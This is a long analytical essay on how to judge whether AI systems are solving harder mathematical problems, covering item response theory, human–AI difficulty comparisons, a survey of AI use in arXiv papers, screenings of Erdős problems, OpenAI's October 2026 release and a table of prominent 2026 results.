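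Ho and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so the estimates of their difficulty are very uncertain and probably too high. Statisticians can keep every estimate finite by penalizing extreme values, as Ho and colleagues do, but the estimate for an unsolved problem would then depend heavily on the size of the penalty. Item response theory therefore can't rank the Erdős conjectures that no system has solved.

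### How a second kind of ability shows up

In the Rasch model, every solver finds the problems hard in the same order. If Problem 2 is harder than Problem 1 for X, it is harder for Y too. A consistent reversal, with one group doing better on Problem 1 and another on Problem 2, means that the problems call on at least two abilities. *Position* (2025) describes a version of the theory for such cases, in which each problem has a weight for each ability. With two abilities, the formula becomes

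P(solved) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*))).

A problem with a large *a*₁ and a small *a*₂ mostly tests the first ability. It can be easy for one solver and hard for another even if both solvers are equally good on average.

People and AI models can find different problems hard. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the data on AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't reproduce both patterns, and a version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one. The four-ability version places the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts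 on abstract puzzles.

The exact positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the model needed extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different places. But the reversal doesn't depend on the model, because it is visible in the raw scores.

A single scale of ability works fairly well for comparing AI models with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that a typical benchmark correlates at 0.90 with the capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, weaker factor mostly separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

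The strong first factor doesn't prove that all these tests measure one underlying ability. Newer models use more computing power and developers work on many skills at once, so scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Human skills did not develop this way, so there is no reason to expect people to fit the same scale.

### How well human difficulty predicts AI success

Studies that compare people and models directly find moderate agreement within one kind of problem. They mostly report rank correlations, which are 1 if two groups put the problems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems and the accuracy of AI models, so models did worse on problems that people rated as harder, but with many exceptions. In *Putnam-like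 dataset summary* (2025), problems at the two highest of six difficulty levels were the hardest for models, but level 4 problems were easier for them than level 3 problems. One suggested reason is that people give high ratings to problems that need long calculations or a lot of recall, which models handle well.

Agreement between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI can look weaker than it is when a test is too easy for the models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 AI models to estimate how hard each question was for them, then compared the estimates with data from real students. The correlations ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. About three quarters of the medical questions were so easy for the models that over 90% of the models answered correctly, and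 the same was true of 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. This left little variation in the models' results to compare with the students' results.

The disagreements were also almost entirely over questions that students found hard and models found easy. On all four tests, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were too hard for most of the models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found a similar pattern. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

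Problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI models too within one kind of problem, but not when a comparison mixes different kinds. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people and to three AI models. As a proxy for difficulty, they used response time for people and the number of reasoning tokens for models. Within each kind of puzzle, the average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as between two models. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and a model was between −0.51 and −0.32.

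An invented example shows how both results can be true.

| Puzzle | Time a person takes | Tokens a model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy arithmetic | 60 seconds | 500 |
| Hard arithmetic | 90 seconds | 800 |
| Easy maze | 15 seconds | 3,000 |
| Hard maze | 25 seconds | 5,000 |

Of the two arithmetic puzzles, the same one is harder for both the person and the model, and the same is true of the two mazes. But the rank correlation over all four puzzles is −0.6, because arithmetic is harder for the person and mazes are harder for the model. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in their real data, where arithmetic was the hardest kind of puzzle for people and the easiest for every model.

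School exams show a similar difference between people and AI. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese school-leaving exams by average mark, once for candidates and once for each of eight AI models. The candidates' ranking had no detectable agreement with any model's, although the rankings for two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5, agreed closely with each other, at 0.86. Candidates got their lowest average mark, 4.78 out of 10, on the 2025 mathematics exam, on which Qwen3.5-27B got full marks.

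This result is weaker than it seems, because with only 18 exams, a measured correlation near zero is consistent with a true correlation of almost 0.5. The candidates also differed between exams. Over 1.1 million people took mathematics and fewer than half as many took history, so a high average may reflect stronger candidates rather than an easier exam.

Problems that are about equally hard for people can differ widely in difficulty for AI, even within one field. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) used three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics on which contestants averaged between 36.8 and 38.5 points out of 100. The AI averaged 67 on one and 25 on another. It scored higher on older tasks, possibly because their solutions were more likely to be in its training data. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026)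 tested models from 2025 on problems from the Kangaroo contest, which is for younger students, and found that the models did not do systematically worse on problems meant for higher grades.

All of these tests use problems that people can already solve, and most are far easier than research problems. If the pattern carries over to research, an expert's rating should help predict which of two graph theory problems an AI system will solve first, but it should be a poor guide to whether the system will solve a graph theory problem before one in differential equations. Difficulty is also more similar across models than between models and people. This makes a frozen model more useful as a yardstick for later models, but the resulting scale would measure difficulty for AI rather than for people.

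### What 32,944 mathematics papers show

If some fields are easier for AI than others, its research results should be uneven across fields. The largest survey so far, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper and answered a questionnaire about what its authors said about AI, supporting its answers with quotations. Volunteers were still checking a sample by hand when the survey came out.

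Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 papers. In 1,712 of them, the use was substantive, meaning AI helped to construct proofs, formulate problems, formalize or verify results, or do similar research work. The most common substantive use was constructing proofs, in 1,225 papers. In the remaining papers, authors used AI only for tasks such as polishing the language, writing code or searching the literature. Substantive use rose from 1.4% of all papers in March to 14.1% in August.

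The papers with substantive use contained 717 records of named open problems. Based on the papers' descriptions, the survey labels 510 as fully resolved, 93 as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. Among the fully resolved records, 329 were proofs of the conjecture and 181 were disproofs.

The 510 is not a reliable count of open problems solved by AI. AI may have done only part of the work, and nobody checked the mathematics for the survey. The same conjecture can also appear more than once, as Erdős and Szemerédi's sum-product conjecture does. Some records are not new solutions. The survey's list of the 50 oldest problems labelled as resolved begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is decades old. The fourth entry is Borsuk's problem, labelled as disproved, although Jeff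 Kahn and Gil Kalai first disproved Borsuk's conjecture in 1993.

Only 329 of the 717 records give the year the problem was posed. Of these, 68 date from before 1990, 24 from the 1990s, 201 from 2000 to 2025 and 36 from 2026. The 50 oldest resolved problems all date from before 1990, so at least 50 of the 68 records from that period (74%) are labelled as resolved, compared with 71% of all records. Old problems therefore don't look harder than new ones in these records. But people who try a problem with AI and fail rarely write a paper about it, whatever the problem's age, so the 71% is not a success rate.

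Substantive use varied widely between fields.

| Field | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive AI use | Substantive share of disclosed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 24% | 13% | 56% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 20% | 12% | 58% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 13% | 8% | 63% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 10% | 6% | 66% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 6% | 2% | 40% |
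| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 8% | 2% | 23% |
| Dynamical systems | 1,166 | 6% | 2% | 32% |

The sixfold difference between combinatorics and numerical analysis could come from how often authors try AI and disclose it, rather than from how well AI works in each field. A paper counts only if its authors tried AI, got something useful from it and said so. Suppose that 40% of authors in one field try AI, half of them succeed and 60% of those disclose it. That field's rate will be 12%. If 10% try it in another field, half of them succeed and 40% of those disclose it, that field's rate will be 2%, although AI worked equally well in both.

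The survey's figures suggest that this matters. The rate of substantive AI use in combinatorics is 5.3 times the rate in partial differential equations. A factor of 3.7 comes from more authors disclosing any AI use, even for editing, and only a factor of 1.4 from a larger share of that use being substantive. Mathematicians may have taken up AI in combinatorics because it worked well there, so the larger factor may not be due purely to habit or honesty.

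The change over time is better evidence about AI itself. Among papers that disclosed any AI use, the share that used it substantively rose from 29% in March to 58% in August. If authors had only become more willing to mention AI, the number of papers that used it for editing should have grown about as fast. The most likely reason for the rise is that models became more capable, though authors may also have tried more ambitious tasks with the same models.

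### Why the Erdős problems fell early

Quanta Magazine says so many early successes were on Erdős problems mainly because of their fields, which are mostly number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. The problems also have short statements and often need little background to understand. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*, observes that AI excels at self-contained, competition-style problems. Liu notes that Erdős problem 397, solved in January 2026, turned out to have been set in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

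A second explanation is that the knowledge needed for a solution was often scattered. Erdős wrote over 1,000 papers, and his problems and their solutions are spread across many sources. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes language models as unrivalled at searching and combining the literature on any mathematical topic. A person would have to know two distant specialities to connect them, while a model has already been trained on text about both.

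Many easy problems had also stayed open through neglect until Bloom's website suddenly drew attention to them. The site collected the problems and gave volunteers somewhere to discuss them. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it also gave AI companies something they could use as a benchmark. Until May 2026, most of the new AI results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. An equally easy set of topology problems without such a list or community would have produced fewer announcements.

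These explanations lead to different predictions. AI has not stalled in fields that need years of background, as it should have if its success depended on problems having few prerequisites. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used advanced number theory, and AI systems have since solved problems in operator algebras and complex geometry and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's judgement that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems was outdated before the year ended.

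The list of the 50 oldest resolved problems in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* shows the same spread. Only three of the 17 problems from papers posted between March and June have no link to combinatorics or number theory, compared with 18 of the 33 from July and August. Those 18 include the Kalton–Peck hyperplane problem in functional analysis, from 1980, and Talagrand's convolution conjecture in probability, from 1989. The models improved in these fields, more specialists there began to use them, or probably both.

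Scattered knowledge and neglect fit this later record better, because both occur in every field. Having a short, elementary statement seems to have mattered mainly because it let more people take part. An undergraduate can give an Erdős problem to a chatbot but would struggle even to state a problem about operator algebras.

The early successes have also led at least one mathematician to stop working on Erdős problems. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no longer any point. If others do the same, the fact that a problem is still open after 2026 will be weaker and weaker evidence that it is hard for people.

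### What the test format adds

Some differences between fields come from the tests themselves. FrontierMath: Open Problems includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, and Epoch AI, which created the set, acknowledges that this gives it "a constructive bent". The problems ask for a concrete object or algorithm and come disproportionately from combinatorics and number theory.

Often the verifier program can check only one of the two possible answers. For example, one problem in the set amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a statement about which shapes count as spheres. The program could recognise a counterexample but not a proof that the conjecture is true.

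This format narrows the choice of problems and probably also raises AI's success rate, because a system looking for an object can often test each candidate itself. Suppose that AI solves 30% of the problems that ask for an object and 10% of all others. It will solve 28% of a set in which 90% of the problems ask for an object, but only 14% of a set in which 20% do. The first figure is a poor guide to AI's performance across mathematics as a whole. The survey of preprints was not restricted to this format, and about two thirds of its fully resolved records were proofs of the conjecture rather than disproofs.

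Lean favours some fields for a different reason. A problem can't be used in a Lean test until someone has written its statement in Lean, which requires a definition of every object it mentions. Jiang and colleagues explain that Lean's library, mathlib, supplies definitions and known results. Whole numbers and finite graphs are easy to express with these, but a problem in an area that the library covers less well may need months of groundwork. When Google DeepMind tested a system on Erdős problems in May 2026, it used only the 353 open problems that people had already formalized, and the system solved nine. The other open problems were left out because of the state of the library, which isn't necessarily related to how hard they are.

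Even problems from a single contest can be given to AI in different formats. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which works in Lean, for most subjects and a separate system with its own symbolic language for geometry. Experts first translated the problems for the two systems, which together scored 28 of 42 points.

Lean's bias against fields that its library covers poorly is shrinking, because AI systems can now write much of the missing groundwork themselves, as they did for the Lean proofs of the unit distance and Riemann results. A gap in the library no longer rules out a field, but it still puts that field's problems at a disadvantage on a test with a fixed budget per problem.

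## What can be concluded from announced solutions?

Most people learn what AI can solve from announcements, and companies and users mostly announce successes. In his August 2026 essay, Tao writes that much of the public evidence is subject to "severe reporting bias". People who announce a solution seldom mention the problems the same system failed to solve. They also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used, how much human guidance the system had, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

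Tao writes the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template with details to fill in: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. A typical announcement names the task but omits the expense, supervision and success rate. First Proof, which Tao cites as a controlled assessment, provides most of these details. He puts the computing cost of its second batch at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

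The easiest gap to notice in announced solutions is that the failures are missing. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed this out on the day in August when OpenAI presented its ten results.

### Solutions that were already in print

Overlap with the literature is harder to spot. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post, and a month later Bubeck and colleagues accurately described the work as a literature search. The searches were useful to mathematicians but were not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open problem.

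A model can also reproduce a published argument from its training data without citing it, and the user may never find out. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". The same concern applies to unpublished work, but outsiders can't check whether a model has used it. According to Liu, researchers suggested that key ideas in OpenAI's August results might have come from their own unpublished work.

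Even careful curators sometimes include problems whose solutions were already known or are wrong. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open and recently solved problems, removed one group theory question after a review showed that the answer was already in the literature. It removed another because the group constructed in the posted solution lacked the required property.

### Two screenings with a known denominator

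Two Google DeepMind studies of Erdős problems reported both the number of problems attempted and the number solved. Feng and colleagues gave 700 problems marked open to Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it and revises it. Automatic checking left few enough answers for people to read, and mathematicians then graded them for correctness and looked for earlier solutions.

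| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that received a clear grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Aletheia solved between 0.7% and 9% of the problems, depending on which row counts as success. The lowest figure is closest to what most readers would mean by solving an open problem, but it isn't an exact success rate. Eight of the 700 problems were certainly not open, others may not have been, and the automatic check may have rejected correct proofs. The number of new solutions is also slightly uncertain, since Liu later credited Aletheia with four autonomous solutions.

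The second study, which Adamczewski and Bloom cite, searched for proofs in Lean and so avoided most of the grading. It resolved nine (2.5%) of the 353 Erdős problems that already had a statement in Lean. A proof in ordinary language can answer an easier reading of the question, as most of Aletheia's technically correct answers did. A Lean statement fixes the reading before the search begins, but somebody still has to check that it is the right one. Jiang and colleagues put fidelity to the intended problem first among six kinds of evidence that a research claim needs.

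With so few successes, both rates are imprecise. Nine out of 353 is consistent with a true rate between about 1.2% and 4.8%, and five out of 700 is consistent with a rate between 0.2% and 1.7%. The higher rate in the second study could be due to a better system, the use of Lean, or the choice of problems, since people tend to formalize statements that are easy to express. Both rates are also out of date, since 17 of Bloom's 68 harder conjectures had been resolved by late October 2026.

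### What the public register counts

Tao also maintains a public wiki page that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It lists full solutions with no known precedent in the literature separately from those that turned out to have one. Partial results, literature searches and Lean versions of known proofs have their own lists. One problem can therefore appear on the page because an AI system solved it, and another because a system found a paper from the 1960s. Counting all the entries would greatly overstate the number of new solutions.

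The page counts contributions but has no column for failures. According to its introduction, unsuccessful attempts mostly go unreported, the problems differ enormously in difficulty, and a problem's open status is provisional. The survey of preprints described earlier also omits failures.

An entry can need considerable interpretation even when the proof is correct. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how #728 became the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution found. The website's statement of the problem was vague. A first AI proof settled one version, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. After a further response from GPT-5.2 Pro, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof on 6 January 2026, and the contributors then agreed that AI had fully resolved the problem. People had to decide which version of the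 question counted and whether their own prompts amounted to mathematical help. Liu describes the problem as minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

In October OpenAI published a much larger set of results and, unlike in August, said roughly how many problems it had tried. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000. The company posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one group per problem, covering 17 fields including number theory, geometry and theoretical computer science.

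Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. These percentages are approximate and count each group as one problem.

| | Number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 4,000 | 100% |
| Groups of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
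| Other progress | 38 | 0.9% |

The headline number of 372 is about 60% higher than the number of problems OpenAI says its model fully solved. Most of the results are general theorems, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples.

Several results would have been major news on their own. One shows that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of at most 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this bound would get an "instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The group theorist Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory part of the list and saw almost all of his field's major open problems.

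Sources differ on how many of the results have been checked with Lean proofs. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, says that about 60% of the groups have a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues give 42%, which seems to be the share of manuscripts. Both figures can be right, because a group may contain several manuscripts, only one of which has a Lean proof.

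When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in general matched the original problems. The match is easier to check for some results than for others. The statement about the zeta function, for example, is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs need human readers to check them, and problems appeared within a day of their release. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts within days. Liu adds that the checking agent OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had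 overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but the share that are faulty is at least that high, since few people could have read much of the release in one day. Some results also depend on others. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions uses two other new results in the release. An error in either one could invalidate the proof, so there may be more faulty results than mistakes.

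OpenAI says that each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing behind its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

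These averages cover only problems on which the model made progress. If OpenAI made one attempt at each of the 4,000 problems and failures cost as much as successes, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per group of results and $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones, so even these figures may be too low.

Almost nothing is known about how OpenAI chose the problems. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complains that OpenAI has not shared how it selected them or how often its attempts failed. The approximate total of 4,000 problems gives a failure rate per problem but not per attempt, because the company may have tried some problems many times. It has published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten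 results. Outsiders can't learn more by running the model themselves, because they have no access to it.

The 9.3% is hard to interpret without the selection rule. It would be far more impressive if specialists had worked on the 4,000 problems for years than if the problems had been neglected. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The longer list may contain harder problems, so the lower rate does not mean that the model got worse.

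### A ranking made by language models

To judge how major the solved problems were, Leech and colleagues used an AI-compiled list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). They count apparent proofs for 90 of its 500 problems. To produce the list, language models compare pairs of problems and pick the more important one, and a statistical model combines these judgements into a ranking. Judgements from OpenAI and Claude models get a weight of 1.00, those from GLM 0.95 and those from DeepSeek 0.90. ProofAtlas says it chose these weights and did not measure them.

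The models rate each problem on how significant a solution would be, how central the problem is to its field, how far its influence reaches, how famous it is and whether it has practical uses. These criteria measure a problem's notability, not the effort needed to solve it. Reading "90 of the top 500" as "90 of the 500 hardest" is the same mistake as reading Epoch AI's four tiers as a scale of difficulty. ProofAtlas states that the list is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of which problems will be solved next.

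Using models as judges helps when the problems come from distant fields. ProofAtlas covers 1,273 problems, and few mathematicians could compare a question about quantum information with one about four-dimensional shapes. But if the models were trained on similar text, their agreement may only reflect which problems that text mentions most. ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty of each rank by refitting its model 1,000 times to resampled comparisons. This shows how much a rank depends on which comparisons the models happened to make, but not whether all the models share a bias.

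The count of 90 has its own problems. ProofAtlas ranks substantial special cases and generalizations separately, so one proof may settle two entries. For example, two entries concern whether programs with very little memory gain anything from random choices, and the October release includes a proof that they don't. Only 148 of the 500 problems have dated notes on whether they are still open. The current edition is also dated 6 October, the same day as the release, so only earlier editions have ratings that the release could not have influenced.

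ProofAtlas could still help test whether importance predicts difficulty. If OpenAI said which of the 1,273 problems it had tried, anyone could compare the success rate in the top 500 with the rate among the other 773. A lower rate in the top 500 would suggest that the more important problems were harder for this model.

### How more attempts can look like more ability

The number of problems tried matters because a solver can solve harder problems just by trying more problems. Suppose that a system of fixed ability has a 10% chance of solving a problem at the first of four levels of difficulty, and that the chance falls by a factor of ten at each further level. The table gives the expected number of solutions at each level when the system tries 100 problems per level, and when it tries 10,000.

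| Level | Chance per problem | Solutions from 100 problems | Solutions from 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |

With 100 problems per level, the hardest problem the system can be expected to solve is at level two, and it has a 1% chance of solving anything at level four. With 10,000 problems per level, it should solve about one level-four problem on average and has a 63% chance of solving at least one. An observer who saw only the hardest success would conclude that the system had advanced by two levels.

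Announcing only the ten hardest solutions makes the illusion stronger. These would typically be nine from level one and one from level two in the smaller trial, but nine from level three and one from level four in the larger trial. Yet about 90% of all solutions come from level one in both trials, so the full lists would show that nothing had changed.

A real improvement can produce the same headline. If a better system needs a tenth of the effort at every level, the earlier formula for effort and difficulty puts its chances of success at about 65%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. With 100 problems per level, the hardest problem it can be expected to solve is at level three. The old system could be expected to reach level three too if its owner tried 1,000 problems per level. Telling the two cases apart requires the success rate at level one, which is about 65% for the better system and 10% for the old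 one.

Large trials also produce more false solutions. If one in 1,000 failed attempts ends in a wrong proof that reviewers accept, 10,000 attempts at level four would produce, on average, one correct solution and about ten wrong ones. The same error rate would matter little at level one, where the system would find 1,000 correct solutions and about nine wrong ones. The hardest results in a large release therefore need the strictest checking, which is a strong reason to want Lean proofs for them.

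The number of solutions in OpenAI's October release can't be explained only by the company trying many problems. It could have tried at most 500 problems from the ProofAtlas top 500, so if the count of 90 is right, the model solved at least 18% of those it tried. A system with a 1% chance of solving each problem would be expected to solve five of the 500. Even if half of the 90 turned out to be duplicates or errors, the rate would still be at least 9%.

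Repeated attempts at the same problem could account for more of it. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 18% chance of solving it in 20 independent attempts. OpenAI's statement that almost all results came from a single prompt doesn't rule this out, because the company could have run the same prompt many times.

### When one success is enough

Some conclusions don't require knowing how many problems were attempted. A single checked solution shows that AI can solve a problem of a certain kind, and no number of failed attempts can refute that.

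Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is a good example from the October release. It implies that, for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. OpenAI's proof has a Lean version, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and nobody seemed to have understood the argument the day after the release.

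A single proof is enough to show that an AI system can prove a conjecture that specialists have spent careers on, even if the model failed on the other 3,999 problems it tried. The cost of the proof, whether $500 or $5 million, matters only if the claim includes a price.

The other two items on Tao's list still matter. If the proof was already in the literature, as happened in October 2025, the system did not solve an open problem. If people supplied the main idea, the success shows what people and AI can do together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved months of expert guidance, so it is weaker evidence of what a system can do alone than a result obtained from a single prompt.

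The kind of problem also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. "A problem that had been open for 60 years" is a poor definition, because it would include a question that someone had already answered in an overlooked remark. "A conjecture on which several specialists are known to have worked for years without success" is better, and the Unique Games Conjecture met that description long before anyone gave it to a model.

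A success at odds of one in 10,000 arguably shows luck more than ability. This hardly matters to someone who wants the theorem, because a computer can discard the failed attempts and a correct proof stays correct however unlikely it was to turn up. But the odds matter a great deal when predicting whether the system will solve the next problem. After its one success at level four, the imaginary system still has a 0.01% chance of solving another level-four problem.

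## How could one show that AI is solving harder problems over time?

The statement that AI is solving harder problems can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The record claim is that AI has solved a harder problem than any it had solved by some earlier date. Supporting it takes two checked solutions and a way to compare the difficulty of the two problems, and failed attempts don't matter. The claim is weak because a record can never fall, and a developer can raise it just by trying more problems, as in the earlier example with four levels of difficulty.

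The typical-problem claim is that the average solved problem is harder than before. Showing this requires a difficulty rating for every solved problem, and the average can fall as systems improve, or rise as they get worse, unless the problems attempted stay similar. Suppose a system tries 100 hard problems and solves 2. A year later, a better system solves 10 of 100 hard problems, and its developer also gives it 1,000 easy ones, of which it solves 500. The typical solved problem has gone from hard to easy, although the new system solves five times as many hard ones.

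The same-budget claim is that a newer system solves problems that an older one can't when both have the same tools and spending limit. Of the three claims, this is the closest to what people usually mean by progress in ability. Showing this requires a controlled test that reports failures, which announcements don't provide.

### The record for 2026

The table lists prominent results from January to early December 2026. Most dates come from Liu. Ages are in years, and a dash marks a missing entry.

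| Date | Result | Age | Advance rating | Earlier attention | Disclosed cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728 | At least 29 | – | – | – | Lean |
| March | Hypergraph problem | 7 | Moderately interesting | Several failed attempts | – | Verifier |
| May | Unit distance conjecture (false) | 80 | $500 prize; Bloom's top ten | Numerous papers | – | Nine mathematicians; later Lean |
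| July | Jacobian conjecture (false in 3 or more dimensions) | 87 | – | Famous | – | By hand; Isabelle, another proof assistant |
| July | Cycle double cover | About 50 | – | Proofs of special cases | – | Lean |
| August | OpenAI's ten results | At least 10 | – | – | About $200 each | Lean |
| August | M23 polynomial | About 40 | Major advance; 3–12 months | 5–10 serious attempts | – | Computation |
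| August | Complex structure on the six-sphere | 79 | – | – | – | Lean |
| September | Navier–Stokes breakdown, with an outside force | About 200 for the equations | – | – | 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean |
| October | 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses (false) | 64 for the older algorithm | – | A dozen papers on shortest paths | 16 million output tokens | Two experts; Lean |
| October | OpenAI's 372 groups of results | Varies | – | Varies | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each | Lean for some |
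| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | About 25 | – | – | – | Two published algorithms |
| October | Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 72 | Half of a $1 million problem | Papers from the 1980s | – | Lean; five experts |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 167 | $1 million prize | Famous, but few working on it | – | Lean |
| November | Navier–Stokes breakdown, no outside force | 26 as a prize problem | $1 million prize | – | – | Lean |

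The cost column has the fewest entries, with four in four different units, including the 88 hours that Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Six of the 15 rows have an advance rating. Most of these ratings are prizes or tiers that reflect notability at least in part, and only Epoch asked for working time, in its questionnaires on the hypergraph and M23 problems. The attention column mostly contains descriptions rather than counts. For example, MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes a mathematician who calls the unit distance problem "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry", but fame doesn't show how many people tried to solve it.

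People have informally judged the difficulty of some of the other problems. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* quotes a Math Stack Exchange user who wrote in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, some smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample eventually found was short, and any mathematician can check it by hand. But according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that finding it took more than a one-line prompt.

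The age column is nearly full, but the ages do not rise steadily. The unit distance conjecture was 80 years old in May, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 25 in October. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes exponentially many steps to solve in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it on 17 October and Anthropic on 26 October, according to the references in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

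The check column is filled in for every result, and since July most entries include Lean. This is good evidence that the results are correct, provided the Lean statements match the problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's October release. Relying on results without Lean proofs is riskier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that human experts have confirmed the errors OSVerify found in OpenAI's preprints.

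The record claim still holds despite these gaps if the dates are far enough apart. Any reasonable ranking of difficulty for people puts the Riemann hypothesis above Erdős problem 728, a minor question solved with known methods. The table can't settle closer comparisons, such as whether the Yang–Mills proof was harder to find than the structure on the six-sphere. It provides no support for the typical-problem claim because it includes only prominent successes.

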